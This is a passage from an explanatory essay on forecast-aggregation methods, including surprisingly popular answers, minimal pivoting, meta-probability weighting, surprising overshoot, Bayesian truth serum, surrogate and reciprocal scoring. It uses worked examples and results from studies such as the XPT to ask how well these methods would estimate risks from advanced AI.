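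Suppose 100 people have read the same material on AI and have no private evidence. Twenty have a worldview that leads them to answer "yes" when asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and the other eighty answer "no". If everyone knows about this split, they predict that 20% will say "yes", and neither answer is surprisingly popular. If they predict only 10%, "yes" is surprisingly popular, and if they predict 30%, "no" is. The evidence about AI is the same in all three cases, so the result depends only on how people expect one another to answer.

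The surprisingly popular method could penalize either side. If strong proponents of AI risk overestimate how many people agree with them, as they seemed to in the XPT, they raise the predicted share for their answer and make it less likely to win. It would be odd to treat that overestimate as evidence that AI is safe.

A defender of the method could reply that intuitions are also private clues, and that people who find catastrophe plausible may have learned something true about how technologies go wrong. But the third premise then requires everyone to know how common those intuitions would be if AI were dangerous and how common they would be if it were not, and nobody has a way to find this out. The premises are easier to accept for questions about the near future, where people disagree mainly because they have seen different results.

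Extinction also makes a poor yes-or-no question because almost nobody thinks it is more likely than not. Asking whether current evidence supports a probability above 1% would split the panel better, but no later event would show who had been right. That question also assumes that the evidence supports the same probability for everyone, which people with different priors dispute. Later versions of the method that output a probability don't need a yes-or-no vote, but they rely on similar assumptions.

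### The nearest data on AI

Nobody appears to have published an application of the method to AI forecasts. The closest data come from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced today's language models. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements and estimated what share of their colleagues would agree. The survey was meant to find out where researchers misjudged each other's opinions, not which opinions were correct.

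The largest gap concerned scale. Only 17% of respondents agreed that existing techniques, given the computing power and data that this century could provide, would be enough to solve any important practical problem in NLP, but on average they had predicted that 47% would agree. The surprisingly popular answer is therefore "no", by 30 points. The gap may reflect private evidence against scaling, but supporters of scaling may instead have been more vocal, or the survey may have missed them. The respondents were about 5% of the researchers who qualified, 73% worked in academia, and Americans were heavily overrepresented compared with the membership of the field's main professional association.

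The survey also shows how rough such predictions are. Respondents completely confident in their predictions missed the true share by 20.9 points on average, and those only slightly confident missed by 18.5. Both errors are larger than the ten-person panel's surprise of 13 points. Averaging predictions removes some of this error, but not the part that everyone shares.

A few of the statements were forecasts that can be checked later. For example, 61% of respondents expected at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 to draw clearly on recent linguistics or cognitive science, and 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited papers of the following ten years. Both shares were at least 12 points higher than respondents had predicted, so the surprisingly popular answer to both is "yes". Because the majority also said "yes", neither forecast can test whether the method finds an informed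 minority.

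## Weighting probabilities by what forecasters expect others to say

The surprisingly popular method gives a yes-or-no answer, but someone deciding how much to spend on reducing a risk needs a probability. Several later methods produce one from the ten panel members' own forecasts and each member's prediction of the others' average forecast.

### Two forecasters who disagree

Suppose one forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and another gives 30%. The organizer knows that one of them has all the other's evidence and more, but not which one, so the right forecast is either 70% or 30%. With no reason to favor either forecaster, the best compromise is 50%, which is certain to be 20 percentage points away from the right forecast.

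Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky proved in *Robust Forecast Aggregation* that no formula using only the forecasts can avoid this kind of error. They measure the average squared gap between the formula's result and the forecast that all the evidence supports, in the situation where the formula does worst. When there are two forecasters and one has seen everything the other has, this error is at least 0.0225 for any formula.

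That figure comes from a case where the prior is 50%. The less informed forecaster moves to 19% or 81%. The better informed one then either learns the outcome for certain or moves to the mirror image of the other's forecast, such as 81% when the other says 19%. About 24% of the time, the organizer sees a 19% and an 81%, can't tell which forecaster is better informed, and has to say 50%, which is 31 points from the right forecast. The plain mean has a higher worst-case error, 0.0625, which occurs when one forecaster knows nothing and says 50% while the other knows the outcome.

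*Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Kong, 2024) shows that asking each forecaster what the other will say removes the error completely in this case. If the 70% forecaster is the better informed, they know what the other saw and can predict the 30% exactly. The less informed forecaster also predicts 30%, because if they expected the other's extra evidence to move the forecast up or down on average, they would already have moved their own. The organizer should therefore use 70%, the forecast that neither predicted.

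Larger panels don't solve the problem, because the same forecasts can still fit either answer, as with Philadelphia and Columbia. Arieli and colleagues proved that no formula using only the forecasts can guarantee much better than saying 50% every time, even for a large panel with independent evidence. Kong gives a formula that also uses meta-predictions, and its error in any given situation of this kind falls to zero as the panel grows.

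Meta-predictions help because they contain information about the prior, which an organizer also needs to extremize sensibly. For the earlier pair of experts who both say 25% on independent evidence, the right combined forecast is 10% if they started from 50%, and 50% if they started from 10%. Suppose experts who start from 50% always end up at 25% or 75%, and those who start from 10% always end up at 5% or 25%. An expert at 25% then expects the other to say 43.75% on average if the prior was 50%, but only 11.25% if it was 10%. One of Kong's formulas applies Bayes' rule with the average meta-prediction in place of the prior. It gives 12.5% when the right answer is 10%, and 47% when the right answer is 50%.

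Sometimes no question about what forecasters expect others to say helps. In an example of Kong's, two people each see a different fair coin land, and the event happens if the coins show different sides. Seeing one coin doesn't help predict whether the two match, so each person forecasts 50%, expects the other to forecast 50%, expects the other to expect 50%, and so on. Together they know the outcome, but the organizer can learn it only by asking what each of them saw.

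### Minimal pivoting

Palley and Soll introduced pivoting in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019) to correct the shared-information problem, the error that averaging can't remove.

*Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* gives an example of how a question about other people can reveal shared evidence. Ten people estimate the sum of eleven unknown numbers, each zero on average. Everyone sees the same number, and each person also sees another that nobody else does. Each person's best estimate is the shared number plus their private one. If the organizer asks one person to predict a colleague's estimate, they will give the shared number, because they know nothing about the colleague's private one. The organizer can then subtract the shared number from each estimate to find the private numbers, and add up all eleven.

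That case is unusually easy. The paper proves that when different groups of experts share different pieces of evidence, removing all the error can take as many questions as there are experts. Some of these questions require experts to reason about what several colleagues believe about one another, which few real panelists could do well.

The simplest version of Palley and Soll's method, minimal pivoting, calculates

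mean forecast + (mean forecast − mean meta-prediction).

In the ten-person panel, the mean forecast is 16% and the mean meta-prediction is (8 × 6% + 2 × 15%)/10, or 7.8%. Minimal pivoting adds the difference of 8.2 percentage points to the mean forecast, giving about 24%. The forecast goes up because the panel's average was higher than its members had expected, which suggests that their private evidence supports a higher probability.

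The right size for the correction depends on how much private evidence the members have. In the model described earlier, each member reports (1 − w)s + wt, where s is the shared estimate, t the private one and w the weight on private evidence. Members don't know their colleagues' private estimates, so they use their own forecast x as the best guess and predict that others will say (1 − w)s + wx. In a large panel, if θ is the true probability, this gives

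mean forecast − mean meta-prediction = w(θ − mean forecast).

The full correction therefore divides the gap by w before adding it. Minimal pivoting adds the gap without dividing it, because the organizer usually doesn't know w.

In the earlier example of 40 shared attempts from a faulty AI test, w is 0.2, the mean forecast is 16%, and the members expect a mean of 7.2%. Minimal pivoting adds the 8.8-point gap to the mean forecast, giving 24.8%. The full correction first divides the gap by w, giving 16% + 8.8%/0.2, or 60%, which is the correct probability. But an organizer who wrongly believed that w was 0.1 would get 104%. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a stronger correction than the minimal one.

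Even minimal pivoting can produce a negative probability when forecasts are small. If a panel's mean forecast is 1% and its members expected the others to average 3%, the result is −1%. When Palley and Soll asked people to predict how often biased coins would land heads, minimal pivoting tended to help most with coins whose true probability was near 50%, and less with those near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of human extinction are close to 0%, so this method suits them poorly.

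### Meta-probability weighting

Martinie and colleagues' meta-probability weighting gives each person a weight proportional to the absolute difference between their own forecast and their meta-prediction, which is their estimate of the others' average forecast. In the model behind the method, people with no private evidence forecast the shared prior and expect the others' forecasts to average the same, so they get no weight. The further private evidence moves someone from the prior, the larger this difference and the greater their weight.

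In the ten-person panel, the difference is 1 percentage point for each of the eight and 45 points for each of the two. The pooled forecast is

(8 × 1 × 5% + 2 × 45 × 60%)/(8 × 1 + 2 × 45) = 56%.

The method gives the two dissenters 92% of the weight without any record of their past accuracy. If they have seen sound test results, 60% is the right answer, and the method comes very close to it.

Meta-probability weighting can let one confident person dominate the forecast. Suppose nine people say 5% and expect the others to average 6%, while the tenth says 99% and expects the others to average 5%. The weighted forecast is 91%. That would be reasonable if only very strong evidence could move someone so far from their colleagues, but a crank who knows that nobody agrees would get the same weight.

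The method also guarantees little for very small panels. For two forecasters with independent evidence, Kong estimates its worst-case error at 0.0556, not much below the plain mean's 0.0625. The worst-case error is 0.0394 for minimal pivoting and 0.0072 for using the average meta-prediction as a prior. The comparison is a little unfair, since pivoting and meta-probability weighting were designed for larger groups.

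### Surprising overshoot and knowledge weighting

Peker uses the same model as pivoting, but to choose a point within the range of the forecasts. In a large panel, the mean forecast is (1 − w)s + wθ. A member's meta-prediction is (1 − w)s + wx, where the member's forecast x replaces the truth θ. A meta-prediction is therefore above the mean forecast exactly when that member's forecast is above the truth.

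The organizer doesn't know the truth but can count the meta-predictions above the mean. If 30% of them are, 30% of the forecasts are too high, so the truth lies at about the 70th percentile of the forecasts. Peker calls the method surprising overshoot.

In the ten-person panel, the mean forecast is 16%, and nobody expected it to be above 15%. The method therefore treats no forecast as too high and returns the highest one, 60%. If the two dissenters had expected a mean of 17% instead of 15%, two of the ten meta-predictions would have been above the actual mean. The method would then have returned the 80th percentile, which is 5%, so a two-point change in two people's meta-predictions would have lowered the final forecast by 55 points.

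The surprising overshoot method never produces an estimate outside the range of the forecasts. Peker sees this as protection against overcorrecting, and it does rule out answers such as 104% or −1%. But in the faulty-test example, nobody's forecast could be higher than 24%, so the method could never reach the correct answer of 60%.

In knowledge weighting, which Palley and Satopää introduced in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, the organizer chooses the weights that bring the weighted average of the members' meta-predictions as close as possible to the panel's actual mean forecast, then applies the same weights to the forecasts. The method assumes that a group that understands what others will say probably also understands the question. In the ten-person panel, the two dissenters' meta-prediction of 15% is closer to the actual mean of 16% than any mixture of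 15% and the others' 6%. Applied strictly, the rule would give the two dissenters all the weight and forecast 60%, although Peker considers it highly unlikely that the method would ignore most of a panel in practice.

All four methods would give the same answers if the test questions had leaked and the right forecast were 5%. Whether to use them depends on how likely the organizer thinks the dissenters' evidence is to be sound. Minimal pivoting has a better expected Brier score than the plain mean if that probability is above 27%. The threshold is 56% for meta-probability weighting and 60% for surprising overshoot.

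### Tests on science questions and coins

Martinie and colleagues tested meta-probability weighting with the 459 online participants and 500 school-science statements described earlier. Participants judged whether each statement was true and predicted the average probability that others would give. The researchers extremized the result by a factor of 2.5, which they had chosen in advance.

The method scored 6.6 points higher than the plain mean and 3.4 points higher than minimal pivoting extremized by the same factor, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the advantage by difficulty.

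| School grades | Gain over the extremized mean | Gain over extremized pivoting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | −0.9 to 3.0 | −2.2 to 0.5 |
| 3–5 | 3.5 to 9.8 | 0.8 to 5.1 |
| 6–8 | 5.9 to 11.6 | 2.9 to 6.9 |
| 9–10 | 3.2 to 9.4 | 1.9 to 6.5 |
| 11–12 | 5.8 to 12.7 | 3.8 to 9.5 |

Meta-probability weighting had no clear benefit on the easiest statements, where nearly everyone knew the answer. It did much better when only some people knew, as the theory predicts. It still did best when Martinie and colleagues tuned the extremizing factor separately for each rival method.

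In the ten-person panel, extremizing is riskier after pivoting than after meta-probability weighting. Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 raises the meta-probability-weighted forecast from 56% to 63%, but it lowers the minimal pivoting forecast from 24% to 5%, which undoes the whole correction.

Wilkening, Martinie and Howe also adapted the surprisingly popular method in *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (2022), using people's confidence instead of their votes. In theory, their version always gives more weight to people with better private evidence, which the original does not. It outperformed the original on a set of 500 questions. People who were more often right on similar questions also had more influence on its answers, which is direct evidence that it was finding people who knew more.

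Peker compared the probability methods using Palley and Soll's data on 48 biased coins. Everyone saw the same sample of flips, and some or all also saw a private sample. Surprising overshoot had the lowest average error in groups of more than 30. In large groups, its errors were typically smaller than those of minimal pivoting (by about 7%), knowledge weighting (8%) and meta-probability weighting (25%). Chance could explain the differences from pivoting and knowledge weighting.

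Peker's data on coins show no clear difference between surprising overshoot and the plain mean in groups of ten. Peker recommends surprising overshoot for moderate or large groups whose members disagree strongly, and suggests simple averages or minimal pivoting for very small groups. AI panels often have strong disagreement but few people who know the subject, so the first trait favors surprising overshoot and the second favors the simpler methods.

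A more recent approach treats skill at predicting the group as a sign of expertise. Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, divide a panel into those who think a statement is probably true and those who think it is probably false, then use the average forecast of whichever side better predicted the whole panel's average. In their example, two of six people think a statement is false and four think it is true. The panel's average forecast is 60%. The two had expected 55% and the four 75%, so the rule uses the average forecast of those two.

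Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals and school science. The table shows how many answers each method got wrong.

| Method | 50 statements about state capitals | 500 science statements |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 | 114 |
| Mean forecast above or below 50% | 23 | 126 |
| Minimal pivoting | 5 | 103 |
| Surprisingly popular answer | 7 | 81 |
| Knowledge weighting | 3 | 98 |
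| More accurate side | 2 | 79 |

The rule did about as well as the best of the more complicated methods, and it is much easier to explain to a policymaker. It works only if people who are right about the question also tend to be better at predicting what the group will say. That was true for both sets of statements, though the link was weaker for harder science questions. In the ten-person panel, the rule selects the two dissenters and gives a forecast of 60%, because their prediction for the group, 15%, is much closer to the actual 16% than the others' prediction of 6%.

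Martinie, Peker and Zhang's groups all seem to have used the same 500 science statements, so their results agree partly because they share questions and participants. The answers were also already known, and some participants had learned them at school.

The methods made much less difference to forecasts of real events. Martinie and colleagues applied the extremized versions to Palley and Soll's data on college basketball and found no significant difference between meta-probability weighting, minimal pivoting and the plain mean. They suggest the panel had no real experts. Zhang and colleagues looked at 120 of the games, and every method they tried picked the wrong winner in 29 to 31. In these games, participants' confidence was a better guide to accuracy than their skill at predicting the group.

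### When everyone knows about the split

So far, the eight have not known that two colleagues forecast 60%. Suppose instead that the split is public. Nobody changes their forecast, but all ten now expect an average of 16%.

| Method | Split unknown | Split public |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pivoting | 24% | 16% |
| Meta-probability weighting | 56% | 32.5% |
| Surprising overshoot | 60% | 60%, or 5% if everyone rounds up to 17% |

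Minimal pivoting now returns the plain mean because the average forecast equals the average prediction of what others would say. Under meta-probability weighting, the eight forecasters are now each 11 points from their meta-prediction, and the other two are each 44 points from theirs. Each group gets half the weight, since 8 × 11 and 2 × 44 are both 88.

The total distance of forecasts above the mean always equals the total distance below it. So when everyone knows the mean, the people above it get half the weight and the people below it get the other half, however many people are on each side. If 99 people said 5%, one person said 60%, and everyone knew the average, meta-probability weighting would give the lone dissenter as much weight as the other 99 people together and forecast 32.5%.

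Surprising overshoot becomes unstable. If all ten forecasters predict an average of exactly 16%, no meta-prediction is above the mean, and the method returns the highest forecast. If they all round up to 17%, every meta-prediction is above the mean, and it returns the lowest. Knowledge weighting and Zhang and colleagues' rule cannot separate the forecasters, because everyone predicts the average equally well.

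The forecasts changed only because the meta-predictions no longer depend on what each person has seen. The two dissenters know as much as before, and the eight have learned nothing new about the test results.

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who share a prior, reason well and have common knowledge of each other's forecasts must end up agreeing. Agranov, Elliott and Ortoleva, in *I know best*, tested whether people treat other people's predictions as evidence. They asked a representative sample to predict unemployment and inflation, with rewards for accuracy, and then asked whether participants would change their answer if most experts or most of their peers had made the other choice. Very few said they would. Forecasters can therefore keep disagreeing publicly even if none of them has private evidence, because they trust their own judgment more.

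AI risk is close to this case. Anyone predicting what AI researchers think about extinction can look up the 5% median from the 2023 survey, and the XPT's medians are just as easy to find. An accurate prediction may show only that someone follows the debate. People who work on AI safety probably read these surveys more than other researchers do, so a rule that rewards accurate meta-predictions could favor their forecasts for a reason unrelated to how dangerous AI is. Meta-probability weighting would have a different problem. If the XPT had consisted of one camp at 3% and another at 0.38%, and everyone had known the average, the method would have returned 1.7% regardless of the size of each camp or the quality of its evidence.

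Publishing forecasts can also make their consensus less accurate. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* found this effect on Estimize, a website that collects forecasts of company earnings. Seeing other users' forecasts made individuals more accurate, but it kept their private information out of the consensus. After experiments confirmed that independent forecasts produced a better consensus, the site began hiding other users' forecasts in November 2015.

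An organizer using meta-predictions for AI should therefore collect them before publishing any results, and ask about something that no well-known survey has covered. For example, a panel could forecast how an unreleased system will score on a new test of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. Members who had seen early results would know that their colleagues had not, and the other members would have no published average to copy. It is too late to do this for human extinction, because most of the people worth asking already know roughly what the others think.

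## Scoring forecasters against one another

Peer prediction scores forecasters by comparing their reports with each other's, without using the outcome. Its inventors mainly wanted to reward honest answers when nobody could check them. Researchers have since used the same scores to find the better forecasters on a panel, so that an organizer can rely on them more. Both uses would help with advanced AI, where many of the most important questions will not resolve for decades. But a score that rewards honesty doesn't necessarily identify the people who know more.

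### Paying for honest answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, needs the same two reports as the surprisingly popular answer: a vote, and a prediction of how the whole panel will vote. Each person's score adds two parts:

1. For the vote, ln(actual share ÷ predicted share) for the answer they chose. The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions.
2. For the prediction, the sum over all answers of actual share × ln(share they predicted ÷ actual share). This is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

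When the ten-person panel votes on whether AI will probably pass the threshold, two members vote "yes" and eight vote "no". The two had predicted that 15% of the panel would vote "yes", and the eight had predicted 5%, so the geometric means are 6.2% for "yes" and 92.9% for "no". A "yes" vote therefore scores ln(20/6.2), or 1.17, and a "no" vote scores ln(80/92.9), or −0.15. Errors in the predictions subtract 0.01 from each "yes" voter's score and 0.14 from each "no" voter's, which leaves totals of +1.16 and −0.29. The ten totals add up to zero, so the "yes" voters' combined gain equals the "no" voters' combined loss.

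Honest votes have a higher expected score because people's own opinions are evidence about how common those opinions are. In the model of the Philadelphia question, someone whose clue points to "no" expects 28.6% of the panel to say "no", while someone whose clue points to "yes" expects only 14.3%. The first person therefore has reason to think that "no" will be more common than the panel predicts. In a very large panel, they should expect a score of 0.32 for an honest vote and −0.14 for a false one. The second person should expect 0.01 for an honest vote and −0.55 for a false one. Prelec proved that, in a large panel with a shared prior, honesty is each person's best choice as long as everyone else is honest.

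*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that the method makes people more honest in online surveys. It also describes a variant called choice matching, in which part of a person's score depends on how well others who chose the same answer predicted the panel's answers. People therefore do best by choosing the answer whose supporters think most like them.

In the ten-person example, though, the two dissenters score +1.16 whether their test results are sound or the test questions leaked. They are equally sincere in both cases, so a rule that rewards honesty should give them the same score. If the questions did leak, an organizer who used the scores as weights would be relying on invalid test results.

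### A stand-in for the outcome

To find the better forecasters, an organizer can compare each person's answers with other people's over many questions. One way to do this is surrogate scoring, which Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, describe along with four similar methods. It has three steps:

1. Average the other members' forecasts and draw a random "yes" or "no" with that probability. If they average 70%, the draw is "yes" 70% of the time. It stands in for the unknown outcome.
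2. Estimate how often such draws are wrong, from the way forecasters' answers agree across questions. Let e₀ be the share of "yes" draws when the event does not happen, and e₁ the share of "no" draws when it does.
3. Score the forecast against the draw and correct for the errors. If the draw is "yes", the corrected score is

[(1 − e₀) × (score if the event happens) − e₁ × (score if it does not)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

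If the draw is "no", e₀ and e₁ trade places, and so do the two scores.

Suppose both error rates are 20% and someone forecasts 90%. The Brier score would be 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it did not. The corrected score is (0.8 × 0.01 − 0.2 × 0.81)/0.6, or −0.257, after a "yes" draw, and 1.077 after a "no" draw. If the event happens, the draw is "yes" 80% of the time, so the corrected score averages 0.01, the same as the true Brier score. A single corrected score is very noisy, so the method needs many questions.

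The method also works only if the panel is right more often than wrong. Patterns of agreement look the same whether the draws are right 80% of the time or wrong 80% of the time, so the organizer has to assume one or the other. If the organizer assumes they are right 80% of the time but they are in fact wrong 80% of the time, someone who knew better than the panel and forecast 90% for an event that happened gets a much worse average score, 0.81 instead of 0.01.

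Proxy scoring is simpler and treats a pooled forecast as if it were the truth. If the organizer of the ten-person panel used the mean of 16% as the proxy, each of the eight in the majority would have a squared gap of 0.012 and each of the two dissenters would have one of 0.194, so the dissenters would score worse no matter how good their evidence was.

The three other methods reward people whose answers rise and fall across questions with those of a randomly chosen colleague. They score someone who always answers "no" no higher than someone who guesses at random, because an answer that never changes gives no information about any particular question.

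### Fourteen datasets

Wang and colleagues tested all five peer scores on 14 datasets. Seven contain forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and a later contest, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. The other seven are Prelec and colleagues' panels on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. For each question, Wang's team kept the ten forecasters with the best peer scores, or a tenth of the crowd if that was more, and averaged their forecasts.

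The table gives average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.5. The ranges cover the five peer scores.

| Method | Seven forecasting datasets | Prelec and colleagues' seven panels | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.169 | 0.410 | 0.290 |
| Extremized log odds (factor of 2) | 0.108 | 0.526 | 0.317 |
| Mean of the top peer scorers | 0.115–0.123 | 0.321–0.344 | 0.221–0.230 |
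| Extremized log odds of the top peer scorers | 0.101–0.112 | 0.375–0.422 | 0.244–0.266 |

Averaging the top peer scorers clearly did best over all 14 datasets. It was significantly better than the plain mean on eight to ten datasets, depending on which peer score was used, and significantly worse on only one. But most of its advantage over extremizing comes from the seven panels on which extremizing failed badly. On the forecasting datasets, extremizing the whole crowd did slightly better than averaging the top peer scorers, and it needed no peer scores.

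The difference seems to depend on how often the majority was right. In the forecasting datasets, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of questions, so extremizing, which pushes the average further in the direction it already leans, usually helped. In one Good Judgment Project dataset, extremizing improved the score from 0.206 to 0.116. In the other seven panels, the majority was right on only 58% to 76% of questions. For the 51 people at MIT who judged state capitals, extremizing worsened the score from 0.452 to 0.681. An organizer who doesn't know which kind of question a panel faces has good reason to prefer the top peer scorers, whose average did reasonably well on both.

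The largest gains came from the two smaller panels on state capitals, where the plain mean scored 0.347 and the top peer scorers between 0.107 and 0.126. Minimal pivoting, which uses people's predictions of one another's answers, averaged 0.423 across Prelec and colleagues' seven panels, slightly worse than the plain mean. Comparing people's answers across questions therefore seems to have been more useful here than asking what they expected others to say.

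The five scores' lists of the top 30% of forecasters had about half of their names in common, and about 60% of the people on all five lists were in the true top 30% for accuracy. In the competitions, the scores from yes-or-no questions also helped choose forecasters for questions with several possible answers.

Peer scoring failed on M4a, one of the two panels that judged art prices. The plain mean scored 0.473 (lower is better), while the top peer scorers got between 0.522 and 0.536, worse than saying 50% every time. This may be because people relied on the same misleading features of the pictures, so those who agreed most with their colleagues were not the best judges.

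The gains were also small in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where people typically answered about 30 questions each. An AI panel that answers a dozen questions would give the method even less data. And because the rule keeps at least ten forecasters, it would keep everyone in the ten-person panel and return the plain mean.

### When agreement punishes an informed minority

The theory behind these scores relies on two assumptions. The first is that the questions are independent and similar, so that a forecaster who is good at some of them is equally good at the rest. The second is that, given the true answer, forecasters' errors are independent of one another.

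The second assumption largely determines what happens to an informed minority. Suppose ten people answer many yes-or-no questions, where yes and no are correct equally often. Eight of them are right 60% of the time, and the other two, whose errors are independent, are right 90% of the time. The table shows how often each person agrees with a randomly chosen colleague.

| | Each of the eight | Each of the two |
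|---|---|---|
| The eight make independent errors | 53% | 61% |
| The eight all copy one source | 91% | 61% |

If the errors are independent, the two experts agree with their colleagues more than anyone else does, because everyone's answers tend towards the truth and theirs do so most. They therefore score highest, even though they are in the minority on some questions. But if the other eight all repeat the same source, they agree with one another even when it is wrong, and the two experts score lowest.

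This may explain why peer scores worked so well on state capitals, even though many people wrongly assume that every state's largest city is its capital. Someone who assumes this gives the same answer each time and earns nothing for it under the correlation rules. People who know some capitals vary their answers in the same way as each other.

A minority can also have extra evidence about just one question. For example, two employees of an AI lab may have seen one unreleased test result but otherwise know no more than the other forecasters. Their peer scores over 50 questions would be ordinary, so a rule that kept only the top scorers could exclude them from the one question where they had extra evidence.

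Wang and colleagues advise caution with peer scores when forecasters discuss the questions first, or when they are AI systems with similar training. The XPT's participants debated for months. They also seem to have had general attitudes to danger, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks too. If such an attitude is mistaken, everyone who shares it makes the same mistake on every question, and a forecaster's peer score would mostly measure how many others share their attitude. In the XPT, 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts estimated the risk of AI-caused extinction, so a randomly chosen colleague would come from the same group 75% of the time for a superforecaster, but only 24% of the time for an expert.

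Once questions resolve, their outcomes can correct some of this. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each forecaster against the combination of the other forecasters' predictions that best fits the outcomes. This reduces the effect of luck. Suppose an event with a true probability of 5% happens. A forecaster who said 6% has a squared error of 0.88 against the outcome, and one who said 50% has a squared error of 0.25. If the best combination of the other forecasts is 4% for both, their errors become 0.0004 and 0.21, so the more accurate forecaster scores better.

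Two informed people could benefit from this method, because each one's good record would improve the standard used to judge the other, but a single informed person would have nobody to confirm what they know. The method could help with short-run AI questions, which are often few and noisy, but it can't score a forecast of human extinction.

### Predicting another group's forecast

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions that may never resolve. It scores forecasters against the opinion of people with good records instead of against the outcome. The organizer splits skilled forecasters into two groups that do not communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the closest predictions win prizes. The organizer can award the prizes within days, even for questions about the next century.

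Scoring forecasters against one another is meant to encourage careful thought, because thinking carefully about the question should be the best way to predict what other careful people will say. Karger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years. Each would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious work. They win only if all three give the same number. If everyone says zero, nobody gains by working harder, so they can keep agreeing on an answer that took no effort.

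But suppose Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work. They must also do it to match her, provided that the prize is worth the effort and they all expect serious work to lead to the same answer. That last condition is hard to accept for AI risk, where people who have studied the subject for years reach very different answers.

In a preregistered experiment in June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether the incentive works. They asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for being closest to the outcomes, and another for being closest to the forecasts of a superforecaster panel. For a third group, the researchers drew the winners at random.

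The typical participant in the reciprocal group was about as accurate as the one in the group scored on outcomes. Their median errors were 0.52 and 0.53 standard deviations below the average error of the third group, whose own median was 0.34 below because a few very large errors had raised the average. When the researchers scored each participant's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes, but still better than the third. Both incentives also led people to spend more time on the survey.

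This is good evidence that people will work to match a panel they respect. It is weak evidence about an informed minority, because ordinary participants had no private information about oil prices. The superforecasters they were trying to match were also competing for prizes based on the outcomes. A contest about extinction could not use outcomes to reward either side for accuracy.

The main weakness of scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers is that it discourages them from reporting private evidence. Suppose one of the two dissenters in the ten-person example has to predict the answer of a group that hasn't seen the test results. The dissenter believes the probability is 60% but expects the group to say 5%, so writing 5% earns the best score. In a model that Karger and colleagues use, people also care about the truth, so they report a weighted average of what they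 believe and what they expect others to say. A dissenter who cared equally about both would write 32.5%. The same article cites a theoretical result by Waggoner and Chen that rewarding people for matching each other's answers elicits common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows that everyone knows, which excludes evidence that only a minority has.

Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. In their example, someone finds a relevant article in a little-known language. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the finder should assume that the other team knows about the article.

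That works for evidence that is hard to find but open to anyone. Results from an unreleased AI system are different, because the few people who have seen them may not be allowed to share them. If each member of the other team had a one in a thousand chance of knowing the results and passing them on, there would be only about a 5% chance that anyone did. A dissenter who expected the team to forecast 60% with the evidence and 5% without it should then predict that the team will say about 8%, if the prize depends on the squared gap between that prediction and the team's actual forecast.

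An organizer can avoid this distortion by asking for two numbers. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend pairing every long-run question with a separate prediction of what the other team will say. A dissenter can then give the event a 60% chance and predict that the other team will say 5%. But the prize rewards only the second number, so forecasters have no incentive except pride or conscience to take care over the first, which is the one decision-makers want.

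### Better predictors, lower estimates

The XPT paired its questions in this way for every date after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the superforecasters and the experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, within each group, the participants who predicted others best tended to give lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction risk. The table compares each group's median AI forecasts for 2100 with the medians for the fifth of that group with the best reciprocal scores. A "catastrophe" here kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

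| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Their top fifth (16 people) | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Their top fifth (5 people) | 3% | 0.24% |

Relying on the top scorers would cut the experts' estimate of extinction risk by a factor of about 12. It would also remove most of the disagreement between the groups, although the expert figure would then depend on five people.

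If people who predict others' forecasts well also judge the world well, these lower numbers deserve extra weight. The Forecasting Research Institute says there is some evidence of such a link for short-range forecasts, but not for long-range ones. The groups' records give little support for this link. Superforecasters had better reciprocal scores than the experts, but they have not been more accurate on the questions with known outcomes. The institute found that, on several AI benchmarks, they assigned lower probabilities than the experts did to the results that occurred.

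The superforecasters' better scores also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. As the institute points out, superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. The experts came from many fields and may have known less about what their fellow experts thought.

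People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which could produce part of the pattern without any difference in knowledge. Suppose every expert gave their own forecast as their prediction of the superforecasters' median. Those whose forecasts were close to 0.38% would score best, so the top fifth of experts would look skeptical. This fits the experts' 0.24% well. It fits the top superforecasters less well, since their median was only a quarter of the group's. But if the score measured gaps in percentage points, a person at 0.088% would miss 0.38% by only 0.3 points, while a person at 3% would miss it by 2.6, so guessing too low would hurt a forecaster's score very little.

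The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source it asked about, not only AI. They may have known more about each danger, but a general habit of giving low numbers, shared by the majority, could explain the pattern equally well.

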